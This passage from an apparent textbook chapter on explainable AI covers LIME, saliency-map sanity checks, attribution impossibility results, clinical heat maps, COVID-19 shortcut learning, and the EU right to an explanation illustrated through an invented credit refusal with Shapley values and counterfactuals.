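$$2.25\,w_{face} + 1.5\,w_{body} + 1.5\,w_{snow} = 1.475$$
$$1.5\,w_{face} + 2.25\,w_{body} + 1.5\,w_{snow} = 1.425$$
$$1.5\,w_{face} + 1.5\,w_{body} + 2.25\,w_{snow} = 1.95$$

The 2.25 is the total weight of the copies that show a given patch, and the 1.5 is the total for a given pair. Each right-hand side is the weighted sum of the probabilities for the copies that show the corresponding patch. The solution is about 0.12 for the face, 0.05 for the body and 0.75 for the snow. With the snow hidden, the surrogate predicts 0.17, while the classifier's output was 0.2. If $K$ is 1, LIME keeps only the snow and refits, which gives the snow a score of 1.95/2.25, or about 0.87.

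Cynthia Rudin objected that extracted explanations must be wrong somewhere, because they are simpler imitations of the model. LIME's imitation is meant to be right only near one input, so it may be wrong elsewhere. Ribeiro and colleagues tested it on classifiers of product reviews that used at most ten words for any review, so they knew which words LIME should find. It found more than 90% of them. LIME can still fail if the classifier behaves very irregularly even close to the input, or if patches can't capture what the classifier responds to. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which hiding patches will not explain because the tone covers the whole image.

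### The husky experiment

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a flawed classifier to test whether explanations would help people notice that it had learned the wrong thing. They chose 20 photographs of wolves and huskies in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. An early layer of Inception, a ready-made neural network from Google, turned each photograph into a list of numbers, and a logistic regression learned to distinguish wolves from huskies using those numbers. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

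The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They saw ten of the classifier's predictions. Eight were right, but the classifier had mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered the questions again. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had named snow or the background as something the classifier might be using.

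| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

These are large changes for such a small group. But there was no comparison group that looked at the photographs twice without seeing explanations, and some students might have worked out the answer on a second look, since both mistakes pointed to snow. The students were right to lose trust in this classifier, but they never judged a reliable one, so we can't tell whether the explanations made them better judges or just more suspicious.

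The explanation was only a set of image patches, and the students had to recognize that they showed snow. That was easy, but it would be much harder to interpret patches that covered part of a lung.

Ribeiro and colleagues state plainly that they produced the fault deliberately, by training a small classifier on 20 hand-picked photographs. The Inception neural network only supplied the numbers the classifier took as input. People often retell the experiment, however, as the discovery of a fault in an ordinary neural network. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, a 2022 paper on hidden faults, describes it as showing that an Inception model relied on snow. The review *Explainable AI in Healthcare* describes a model with reasonable results that turned out to rely on the background. The experiment is evidence that people can recognise a fault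 when an explanation points to it, but it does not measure how often ordinary classifiers have such faults or how often LIME would find them.

### Heat maps that ignore the model

LIME's coloured patches are one kind of heat map. Many other kinds require access to the inside of the network. The simplest, a gradient map, colours each pixel by how much a tiny change in it would change the label's score. SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of the picture. Guided Backpropagation computes a gradient map but discards negative values at each layer as it works backwards through the network. Grad-CAM produces a coarser map. It weights each pattern that the last image-processing layer has detected according to its effect on the label's score, then colours the regions where the patterns occur.

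If a heat map describes what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, one block of layers at a time, starting from the output. Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed. Maps from Guided Backpropagation did not, and neither did those from Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with Grad-CAM. A developer using either of these last two methods could therefore see a clear outline of a bird even after the network had lost what it learned about birds.

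In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training pictures, so the labels no longer depended on what the pictures showed. They trained the network until it had memorised more than 95% of these labels, but it could only guess on new pictures. Its Guided Backpropagation maps of handwritten digits still covered most of the digit, so they looked like sensible explanations.

Adebayo and colleagues compare these maps to the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in a picture without any model or training. They also explain why the two look alike, using a very simple network that slides one small filter across the picture. The same units are active throughout a uniform area, so the gradient is constant there. A different set of units is active at an edge, so the edge shows up in the map even if the filter's weights are random. A viewer who sees the outline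 of a bird may then take it as the reason for the label "bird".

These tests can rule a method out for some uses, but passing them doesn't show that its maps are accurate. Failing them may not be conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the pictures and the task. When each picture contained several objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted that object, and its maps looked different from those of a random network.

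### Faults that nobody planted

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) repeated the husky test with a stricter measure. Participants studied examples of a biased classifier's predictions, with or without heat maps, and then predicted its output for new photographs. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* explains that the classifier got half of the test photographs wrong, so knowing about dogs was no help. Participants who saw maps made with Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or occlusion (hiding one part of the picture at a time) predicted the classifier's output significantly better than those who saw no maps. The thesis *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a further control group, who saw maps computed from the photograph alone. They did worse than those who saw no maps, so the benefit did not come merely from having something colourful to look at.

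The same researchers then tested the heat maps on mistakes that nobody had planted, which a classifier made on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. None of the heat maps helped people predict these mistakes. A likely reason is that snow explained everything the husky classifier did, whereas an ordinary network's mistakes have many causes.

Ribeiro and colleagues also have better evidence, from a text classifier. They trained it on a standard collection of newsgroup posts to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It was right on 94% of held-out posts, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. In the training data, 99% of the posts that contained "Posting" were about atheism. That link was an accident of the data, and many researchers had published classifiers with the same weakness without noticing.

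On web pages about religion, which had no such headers, this classifier was right only 57.3% of the time. Another version, trained after researchers removed many of the misleading words, scored 69.0%, although it had done worse on the original posts. People recruited online, who were not machine-learning experts, could usually tell from explanations which version would do better in the real world. In another experiment, similar recruits marked words that the faulty classifier should ignore. Three rounds of marking and retraining, each taking under four minutes, made it much more accurate on the web pages. The explanations therefore helped people repair the classifier as well as diagnose its faults. But these explanations were made of words, which already have meanings, and a reader needs no special knowledge to see that "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism.

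Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested what happens when the user does not know what to look for. They trained some networks on pictures in which a cue (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) indicated one of the labels, and others on pictures without the cue. The tasks were judging bone age from hand X-rays, grading knee arthritis and naming dog breeds. They counted a network as faulty if adding the cue to a picture switched its answer to the associated label more than 85% of the time.

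Gradient-based heat maps marked the tag when the network relied on it, but often also when the network ignored it. The researchers compared each map with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. For dog breeds, maps of the faulty network scored between 0.71 and 0.88, depending on the method, and those of the sound network between 0.73 and 0.81. Someone looking at these maps would have had little chance of telling which network was faulty. For blurred backgrounds, the maps were unreliable even when the researchers knew about the blur.

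They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier on a scale from 1 to 5. Some had been warned about misleading cues. Among those who had not, the median rating of the faulty classifier was 4 with no explanation and 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation in the study, which suggests more doubt but not rejection. Among those who had been warned, the median was still 3 with SmoothGrad maps, and only TCAV lowered it to 2. TCAV measures how much a concept chosen by the user, such as the tag, affects a label, so it works well for people who already suspect the right cue.

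*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is less pessimistic. It proposes another way to measure whether explanations carry information about an unknown cue, and argues that some of them may be effective. A small experiment in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) also gives some reason for hope. A network trained with a marker in the corner of one class of pictures was right 98% of the time when the marker was present and 63% when it was not. On pictures without the marker, the hottest point of the Grad-CAM map still fell in the empty corner 92% of the time, compared with 56% for gradient maps. A hot spot in an empty corner is strange and might make a developer curious, but the experimenters already knew which corner to check.

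### What attribution scores cannot settle

LIME has no mathematical guarantee that its scores answer a user's question. Some other attribution methods have properties that sound like such a guarantee, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that these properties can be of little use. The theorem concerns methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a baseline, such as a black image or the training data. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients on the way from a baseline image to the real one, while SHAP divides the output among the features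 using Shapley values, a rule from game theory.

The theorem has two main conditions. The feature must be able to vary around its present value, and the baseline must include values outside that neighbourhood. The family of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with simple bent-line behaviour elsewhere, which moderately large neural networks are. Now suppose a user wants to know from the scores alone whether the model's output changes when the feature changes slightly. Let sensitivity be the chance of correctly answering yes, and specificity the chance of correctly answering no, each for the least favourable model. Then

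$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss does equally well, with 0.5 for both.

We can see why from two models that each have one feature. The baseline is 0 and the present value is 1, so completeness requires the score to be $f(1) - f(0)$. The first model outputs 0 everywhere. The second model's output falls from 0 to −1 as the feature rises from 0 to 0.5, then climbs back to 0 at 1 and keeps rising. The feature gets a score of 0 in both models. But if it moves from 1 to 1.1, the first model's output stays the same and the second's rises by 0.2. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs exist for every local behaviour a user might ask about.

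This is a worst case, and the methods could in principle do better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested networks trained on five tables of data and three sets of images. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all the tests. LIME and gradients, which the theorem does not cover, sometimes did much better on tables, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image result doesn't transfer directly to the husky experiment, because the researchers asked about single pixels, which are far smaller than a patch of snow, and used a version of LIME that added noise instead of hiding patches.

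Their remedy is to test the model directly by changing the feature many times and recording the output. Suppose that the output can change at most as fast as the feature. Five random trials can then test whether moving one feature by up to 0.05 can change the output by 0.01. They detect such a dependence with a probability of at least $1 - 0.6^5$, or 92%, and never give a false positive. The number of trials needed rises steeply with the number of features. For ten pixels of a watermark, a similar guarantee takes roughly 20,000 trials. The user also has to suspect the watermark before testing for it.

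### Heat maps in the clinic

Doctors generally like heat maps. According to the systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 97 clinicians in one study gave Grad-CAM high ratings for understandability and trust. The more rigorous studies in the review are less encouraging. In one, 35 neurosurgeons were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI system's prediction, and 88.5% when they also had SmoothGrad maps. When the surgeons changed a decision because of the maps, the change was for the worse 31% of the time.

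A heat map might still be useful as an alarm if it highlighted the wrong part of the image whenever the network made a mistake. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested this on two networks trained on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and then applied to X-rays from Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the networks' reported findings were false, depending on the network and the site, so the heat maps had many errors to flag.

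For each reported finding, the researchers measured how strongly the heat map concentrated on the chest. They then calculated how well this measure separated right findings from wrong ones, with 0.5 meaning no better than chance. For one convolutional network, Grad-CAM maps scored 0.484 at the NIH, where findings with more concentrated maps were slightly more likely to be wrong, and 0.618 in Hanoi, where they were more likely to be right. The network's own confidence scored 0.646 at the NIH and 0.685 in Hanoi. Adding the maps to a detector that already used confidence brought no worthwhile improvement at any site and made it worse in Hanoi. LIME did no better, scoring 0.411 for the same network at Stanford, which is worse than chance.

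The Grad-CAM maps in this study had passed the weight-randomisation test, which showed that they depended on what the networks had learned, but they still did not reveal which findings were wrong. The study had no human readers, and a radiologist might notice something that a measure of how much the map concentrates on the chest would miss, such as a highlight on the wrong part of a lung. But a hospital that wants a warning about individual cases would do better to start with the network's confidence.

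### The COVID-19 shortcuts

The best defence of heat maps comes from serious faults that nobody had planned. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers reported networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way and found that they had mostly learned shortcuts instead of signs of the disease.

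The X-rays of COVID-19 patients came from a public collection of 408 images, many taken from figures in scientific papers, while the X-rays without COVID-19 came from a single American hospital. A network could therefore use any consistent difference between the two collections to classify the images. When DeGrave and colleagues tested their networks on X-rays from Spain, predictive performance fell by half.

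That drop showed that something was wrong, and heat maps helped to identify the problem. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, as they should, but they also frequently highlighted the letters marking the patient's left or right side, arrows drawn on the images, and the edges of the picture. DeGrave and colleagues also trained a different kind of network to make X-rays of patients without COVID-19 resemble those of patients with it, and the reverse. This network changed the lungs, but it also added and removed side markers and altered the borders.

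They then swapped the side markers between images of infected and uninfected patients and ran the classifiers again. A marker in the style common among infected patients raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the opposite swap lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect. Moving the shoulder region to the top of the image also raised the odds, because patients in the two collections had been positioned differently. The heat maps had helped them choose what to test, and Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of direct testing.

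Testing at another hospital would not have exposed all of this. Relying on patient positioning also partly worked on the Spanish data, so some of the networks' remaining performance there still came from positioning rather than disease. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that signs of the disease accounted for only a minority of the performance that remained.

Unlike Adebayo and colleagues' unwarned participants, the researchers knew how the data had been put together, had reason to suspect the markers, and could look at many maps before anybody relied on the networks. Heat maps still would not have found every shortcut, because a property like sharpness or a sepia tone has no specific location for the map to colour. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* examined COVIDx, another public collection of COVID-19 X-rays, using networks that each detect one kind of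 shortcut. If such a network can separate infected from uninfected patients, the shortcut is present. The infected and uninfected images differed in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals.

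## A customer refused by an automated credit score: one decision, several audiences

The researchers who studied heat maps wanted to know whether a model was reliable, but a person refused by a model usually wants to contest the decision and may know nothing about machine learning. In a dispute over a €10-a-month phone contract, the EU's highest court defined what kind of explanation such a person can demand.

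### The refused phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused to sign or extend a contract with a customer, called CK in the court papers, because of her credit standing. The operator had relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which sells credit assessments. CK went to the Austrian data protection authority to obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved". The phrase comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law.

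The authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to provide the information. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that, because of a trade secret, it did not have to tell CK more than it already had. In October 2019 the Austrian court found that the company had broken the GDPR. The company had to either give CK the information or at least explain properly why it could not.

According to the judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the company had given CK a score and a statement that certain socio-demographic data about her had been "given equal weighting". This explanation was short and easy to read, but it did not fit the refusal. The information she received showed very good credit standing, while the assessment behind the refusal treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

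The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the 2019 decision, declined to do so because it thought the company had done enough, although CK had received nothing new. She then went to Vienna's Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to help it work out exactly what the company had to hand over.

The expert wanted CK to receive the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value the formula assigned to each fact about her, and the ranges within which different facts received the same value. Richard de la Tour (2024), the CJEU's legal adviser on the case, reports in his opinion *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that the expert believed CK could not understand her profile without the formula. The expert also wanted her to see at least 25 comparable profiles of other people, with their names, so that she could check whether the company had used the formula it disclosed.

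This is close to what a developer would consider a complete explanation. It would also have exposed other people's personal data and what the company regarded as its trade secret. In February 2022, the Vienna court asked the CJEU what the GDPR required.

### What the company has to explain

The CJEU ruled on 27 February 2025 that the GDPR gives people in CK's position "a genuine right to an explanation". The company must explain concisely and intelligibly the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data to produce the result, so that she can understand which of her data it used. The explanation's purpose determines this content, because she needs to understand the reasons for the decision to give her view of it and contest it.

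Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. With the formula, CK would have to work out for herself which term had led to the refusal. A list of every step would be as hard to follow as a printout of a neural network's activations. But the company can't use the complexity of its system as a reason to explain nothing.

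The CJEU suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the company to tell CK to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, although the judgment does not use the term. The company must also explain why its actual assessment differed from the favourable result it had shown her.

"Actually applied" requires an explanation to be faithful, and "intelligible" requires that its audience can understand it. An explanation can meet one requirement and not the other, as the "equal weighting" statement had shown. CK could tell that something was wrong only because the refusal contradicted her good score. If the company had sent her a bad score with an equally empty explanation, she would have had much less reason to doubt it. The Vienna court had raised this concern, pointing out that a right to information that nobody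 can verify would allow companies to provide false information.

The CJEU ruled that if a company thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data, it must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the customer may see. Austrian law had excluded access as a rule whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule.

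So CK can receive an explanation that she can use, and officials with the power to demand the formula can check whether the explanation is true. But the customer has to rely on somebody else's check, a problem the Vienna court had raised in its questions. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on a consumer law blog, calls the ruling a first step because consumers still have no right to obtain the secret information directly.

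The CJEU only interprets EU law in cases like this. The national court has to decide the dispute, according to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), so the judgment does not contain the explanation that CK should have received. In March 2025 the Austrian data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade body for financial services firms to make them aware of the duty.

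### The law in December 2026

The GDPR right covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the firm that receives the score draws strongly on it. The right can therefore apply to Dun & Bradstreet's scoring, even though the phone operator refused CK.

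Scholars had argued for years about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation. In a well-known 2016 paper, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that it did not. The word "explanation" appears only in the regulation's introductory recitals, which are not binding. In the 2025 judgment, the court derived the right from the binding article on access to information, which it read in light of those recitals.

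*The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, 2026), a blog post on the law, describes a newer right in Article 18(8) of the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026. If a lender's assessment of a consumer involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask for a clear explanation, human involvement and a review of the decision. The assessment only has to involve such processing, so a lender can't avoid the duty by having an employee approve each result. The directive covers credit agreements, so it might not apply to an ordinary phone contract like CK's.

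Under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, someone harmed by a decision that an organisation made using certain high-risk AI systems has the right to ask it to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* confirms that these systems include those used to evaluate people's creditworthiness. This right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

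It is doubtful whether somebody refused credit today can use Article 86. *Article 113* of the Act sets the timetable, which the EU changed in July 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Article 86 formally already applies, because the general date is still 2 August 2026 and the article is not among the exceptions in *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. But the rules that classify credit scoring as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the same date. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), a law firm's guide, warns companies not to assume that the EU has postponed the whole Act.

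The United States has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, whether a person or a computer makes the decision. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires the statement of reasons to be specific and to include the principal ones. A typical reason is that the applicant's card balances are too high compared with the credit limits. It isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score. The official commentary says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant, and that lenders need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

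The American notice therefore briefly lists causes, while the CJEU suggests stating what would have changed the result. These two explanations of the same decision can involve different facts.

### An invented refusal

Suppose that a lender scores applicants with the formula

$$z = -1 + 0.05\,(\text{income}) - 0.9\,(\text{missed payments}) + 0.1\,(\text{years at address})$$

Income is in thousands of euros, and the lender approves anyone whose score $z$ is at least 0. One applicant earns €30,000, has two missed payments on record and has lived at the same address for a year. The applicant's score is −1 + 1.5 − 1.8 + 0.1 = −1.2, so the lender refuses the application.

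To say which fact mattered most, we need to compare the applicant with someone else. The lender's average applicant earns €40,000, has 0.5 missed payments and has spent five years at the same address, which gives a score of 1.05. Each feature's contribution is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average applicant's.

| Feature | Weight | Applicant | Average applicant | Contribution |
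|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 0.05 | 30 | 40 | −0.5 |
| Missed payments | −0.9 | 2 | 0.5 | −1.35 |
| Years at address | 0.1 | 1 | 5 | −0.4 |

The contributions add up to −2.25, exactly the difference between 1.05 and −1.2. Missed payments account for 60% of it.

Like the pneumonia model, this formula is readable, so the lender can take the contributions straight from the calculation. A lender using a neural network would need a separate method to extract them.

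### Shapley values

The most popular such method, SHAP, uses Shapley values. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide what a group earns among its members when some members contribute more alongside certain others. SHAP treats the features as the members and divides among them the difference between the applicant's score and the average applicant's.

We start with the average applicant and replace one feature at a time with the real applicant's value. Lowering the income takes the score from 1.05 to 0.55. Adding the missed payments takes it to −0.8, and shortening the time at the address takes it to −1.2. There are six possible orders in which to make these three replacements. A feature's Shapley value is the average change that it causes over all six:

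$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

$N$ is the set of all $n$ features, and $S$ is a set of features we have replaced before feature $i$. $v(S)$ is the score with the applicant's values for the features in $S$ and average values for the rest. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

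In our example, the order makes no difference because the formula multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Lowering the income by 10 always lowers the score by 0.5, whatever the other values are. Each feature has the same effect in all six orders, so its Shapley value, which is the average of those effects, equals its contribution in the table.

Shapley values become useful when features interact. Suppose the lender subtracts another 0.6 points from the score of anyone who earns less than €35,000 and has more than one missed payment. The applicant's score is now −1.8. Whichever of the two features we replace second triggers the penalty, and each comes second in half of the orders. The Shapley values therefore split the penalty equally: income gets −0.8, missed payments −1.65 and years at address still −0.4. Blaming the penalty on only one of the two features would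 be arbitrary, because neither causes it alone.

Shapley proved that this is the only rule that meets four conditions. The shares must add up to the total, a member who never makes a difference must get nothing, interchangeable members must get equal shares, and when two games are combined, each member's share must be the sum of their shares in the two games. People often call such a division fair, but "fair" here describes how the rule divides a score among features, not how the lender treated the applicant.

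The calculation also grows quickly with the number of features. Three features have eight combinations of replaced and unreplaced values, but twenty have more than a million, so software usually estimates the result or uses shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

### Why the main reason can change, and may be no use

The American commentary allows a lender to identify the principal reasons for a low credit score by finding the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average, either of all applicants or of those who only just passed. The reasons depend on which average the lender uses.

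Suppose that applicants who only just pass have, on average, an income of €46,000, 1.5 missed payments and two years at their address. Their score is 0.15. Compared with them, our applicant loses 0.8 points through income, 0.45 through missed payments and 0.1 through time at the address, so income is now the main reason. Both answers are faithful to the formula, and the lender could presumably report either. "Your missed payments were the main reason" is therefore incomplete, because it omits the comparison with the average applicant.

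An applicant may also be unable to do anything about the main reason. The missed payments, for example, are in the past. A Shapley value depends on how unusual a fact is and how much weight the model gives it, but not on whether anybody can change it. If the law allowed a lender to use age, the lender could follow the rule perfectly and still tell an applicant that the main problem was their age.

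A reason the applicant cannot change is still worth knowing, because it may be false. If the applicant never missed those payments, the explanation shows which record to dispute. For an applicant who wants to contest the decision, finding such an error may be more useful than learning a true reason they could change.

### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed a different kind of answer in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). They wanted it to help people understand a decision, contest it, and find out what to change to get a better result next time.

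To find one, a program searches for an altered applicant $x'$ who is as close as possible to the real applicant $x$ but gets the desired output $y'$ from the model $f$:

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda\,\big(f(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x')$$

The squared term penalises an output that misses the target, and $d$ penalises distance from the real applicant. The program keeps increasing $\lambda$, which raises the penalty for missing the target, until the altered applicant's output is close enough to the target.

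The distance has to combine changes measured in different units, such as euros and years. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by how much the feature typically varies among people, then adding up the results. Suppose the typical variation is €10,000 for income, one payment for missed payments, and three years for time at an address. The fourth column below gives the resulting distances. The last column gives the distances if the typical variation for missed payments is half a payment instead.

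| What would have been different | Score | Can the applicant do it? | Distance | Distance with the other scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No missed payments | 0.6 | No, unless the record is wrong | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Income of €54,000 | 0 | Rarely | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 13 years at the address | 0 | Only by waiting 12 years | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| One missed payment and an income of €36,000 | 0 | Only in part | 1.6 | 2.6 |
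| One missed payment and four years at the address | 0 | Only in part | 2.0 | 3.0 |

All five rows are true, and a lender can choose which ones to send. The closest row is the combination of one missed payment and a slightly higher income on the first scale, and an income of €54,000 on the second. The model does not determine which scale is right. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several varied counterfactuals, which makes it harder for a lender to mention only the convenient one.

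The table also shows that telling customers what they could change may not help them much, since few people can get an 80% pay rise. A program can exclude changes that nobody can make, such as becoming younger, but only if somebody specifies what is feasible for people in different circumstances.

Facts about a person can also be linked in ways that the model does not represent. Suppose the applicant finds a job that pays €54,000 but has to move to another city to take it. Time at the address drops from one year to zero, the score becomes −0.1, and the lender refuses again. The letter described the formula correctly but misled the applicant about how to get approved. It could also go out of date if the lender retrains the model before the applicant returns.

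Three counterfactuals are enough to work out our invented lender's whole approval rule. The rows that change only income, only time at the address, or both income and missed payments all lie exactly on the boundary between approval and refusal, and these three points determine the boundary completely. Lenders may like counterfactuals because they seem to reveal little of the model, and for a complicated model this is probably right.

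None of these explanations shows that the decision was right. A program finds a counterfactual by running the model on altered inputs, so the result depends on the model's weights, whether or not they are justified. The lender may be wrong to treat a second missed payment as seriously as the first, or years at an address may not predict whether people repay. The applicant's letter would not reveal either error. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that counterfactuals do not provide the statistical evidence needed to judge whether a system is biased.

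Several studies from 2026 make similar but more general complaints about explanation and the law. SmarterArticles reports that a systematic review by Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber found that academic work meant to connect law with explainable AI mostly fails to do so, and that Łukasz Górski, a legal scholar, calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction". It also describes an argument by three researchers in Germany that the most popular explanation methods cannot, for mathematical reasons, show whether a decision was wrong. The invented refusal illustrates the last point, since its Shapley values would still add up if every weight in the formula were wrong.

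The applicant can still use the explanations to contest a decision, by comparing the stated facts with what really happened or by arguing that a factor should not count. But the argument needs evidence from outside the explanation, and some of it, such as how often people with similar scores repay, is available only to the lender or to someone who can compel the lender to cooperate. Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale had already argued in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017) that people with a complaint generally want something done about it, and that independent audits might help them more than explanations.

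### The same refusal written for four readers

The applicant needs to know what the lender used, what counted, and how to object. A letter might read:

> A computer system decided your application. It used your income (€30,000), the two missed payments on your credit record and the year you have spent at your address. Compared with our average applicant, your missed payments counted most against you. The system would have approved you with no missed payments, or with an income of €54,000. Correcting only one of the two missed payments would not change the result by itself. If a missed payment is a mistake, or there is something we should know about it, you can reply to this letter and a member of staff will look at your application again.

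The letter doesn't give the scoring formula, but everything in it follows from the formula. A lender could easily leave out the last sentence, which saves the applicant from a pointless dispute over a single payment. The letter would probably come close to what the CJEU asked for, though a court could want more about why the lender uses these facts.

Now the applicant replies, and a clerk has to decide whether to overrule the system. The clerk can telephone the applicant and look at documents, and needs to know which documents would matter:

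> The applicant scored −1.2, and the pass mark is 0. If one of the two missed payments is an error, the score rises to −0.3 and the system would still refuse the application. If both are errors, the score rises to 0.6 and the system would approve it. The system has no information about why the applicant missed the payments or whether they have savings. You may approve the application yourself, but you need to record your reason.

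This note gives as much space to the system's limits as to the score. A clerk who sees only "refused, high risk" will struggle to do more than repeat the computer's decision, and the right to human involvement would then be worth very little.

For the developer, who can change the model, the numbers come first:

> The inputs are 30 for income, 2 missed payments and 1 year at the address. The score adds a constant of −1, +1.5 for income, −1.8 for missed payments and +0.1 for years at the address, for a total of −1.2. Compared with the average applicant, income lowered the score by 0.5, missed payments by 1.35 and years at the address by 0.4. The applicant disputes one missed payment, so one check is whether the import from the credit agency counts late corrections. The formula also subtracts 0.9 for every missed payment. Comparing actual defaults among people with one and two missed payments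 would help show whether that is right.

The contributions show where a mistake would have had the largest effect, which is a sensible place for the developer to start looking, but they do not show whether anything is broken.

The regulator can obtain things that nobody would send to an applicant:

> We enclose the formula, the record of this decision, and all our decisions from the six months before and after it. Entering 30, 2 and 1 into the formula gives −1.2, so you can confirm that our letter described the rule we used. Young people have often spent less time at their address, so we also enclose approval and default rates by age group, and a comparison of the formula's accuracy with and without time at address.

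The first half of this file is used to check whether the explanation given to the applicant was faithful, as the expert in CK's case had wanted to do. The second half covers the model as a whole. A refusal that looks reasonable on its own may be part of an unreasonable pattern, which the regulator can see only by looking at many decisions together.

All four texts describe the same calculation and are consistent with one another, but each would be nearly useless to the others' readers. The applicant can't use default rates by age group, and a regulator who received only the applicant's letter would have to trust the lender's account.

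### When the experts misread the chart

Developers, like the applicant, may need a simple explanation. Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues tested this in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), watching 11 data scientists work with explanation tools and then surveying 197 more. The tools were SHAP and one that displayed additive models made of curves, like the pneumonia model. Rich Caruana, who had led the work on the pneumonia model, was one of the researchers.

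The participants examined a model that used census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. Kaur and colleagues had put common faults into the data. For example, they had replaced the ages of some high earners with 38, the average age, as careless developers sometimes do when a value is missing. As a result, people aged exactly 38 seemed much more likely to earn over $50,000.

Someone who understands the chart should find such a spike suspicious. One participant noticed that age 38 had the strongest effect on income, did not know why, and accepted it because the explanation showed it so clearly. Kaur and colleagues found that data scientists trusted the tools too much and often misused them, and that few could accurately describe what the charts displayed. Some believed a tool's output partly because the tool was polished and publicly available.

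The participants worked with a model and data that other people had prepared, so they might have done better with their own. But developers often inherit models from colleagues, and a regulator's technical staff always examine models that somebody else built.

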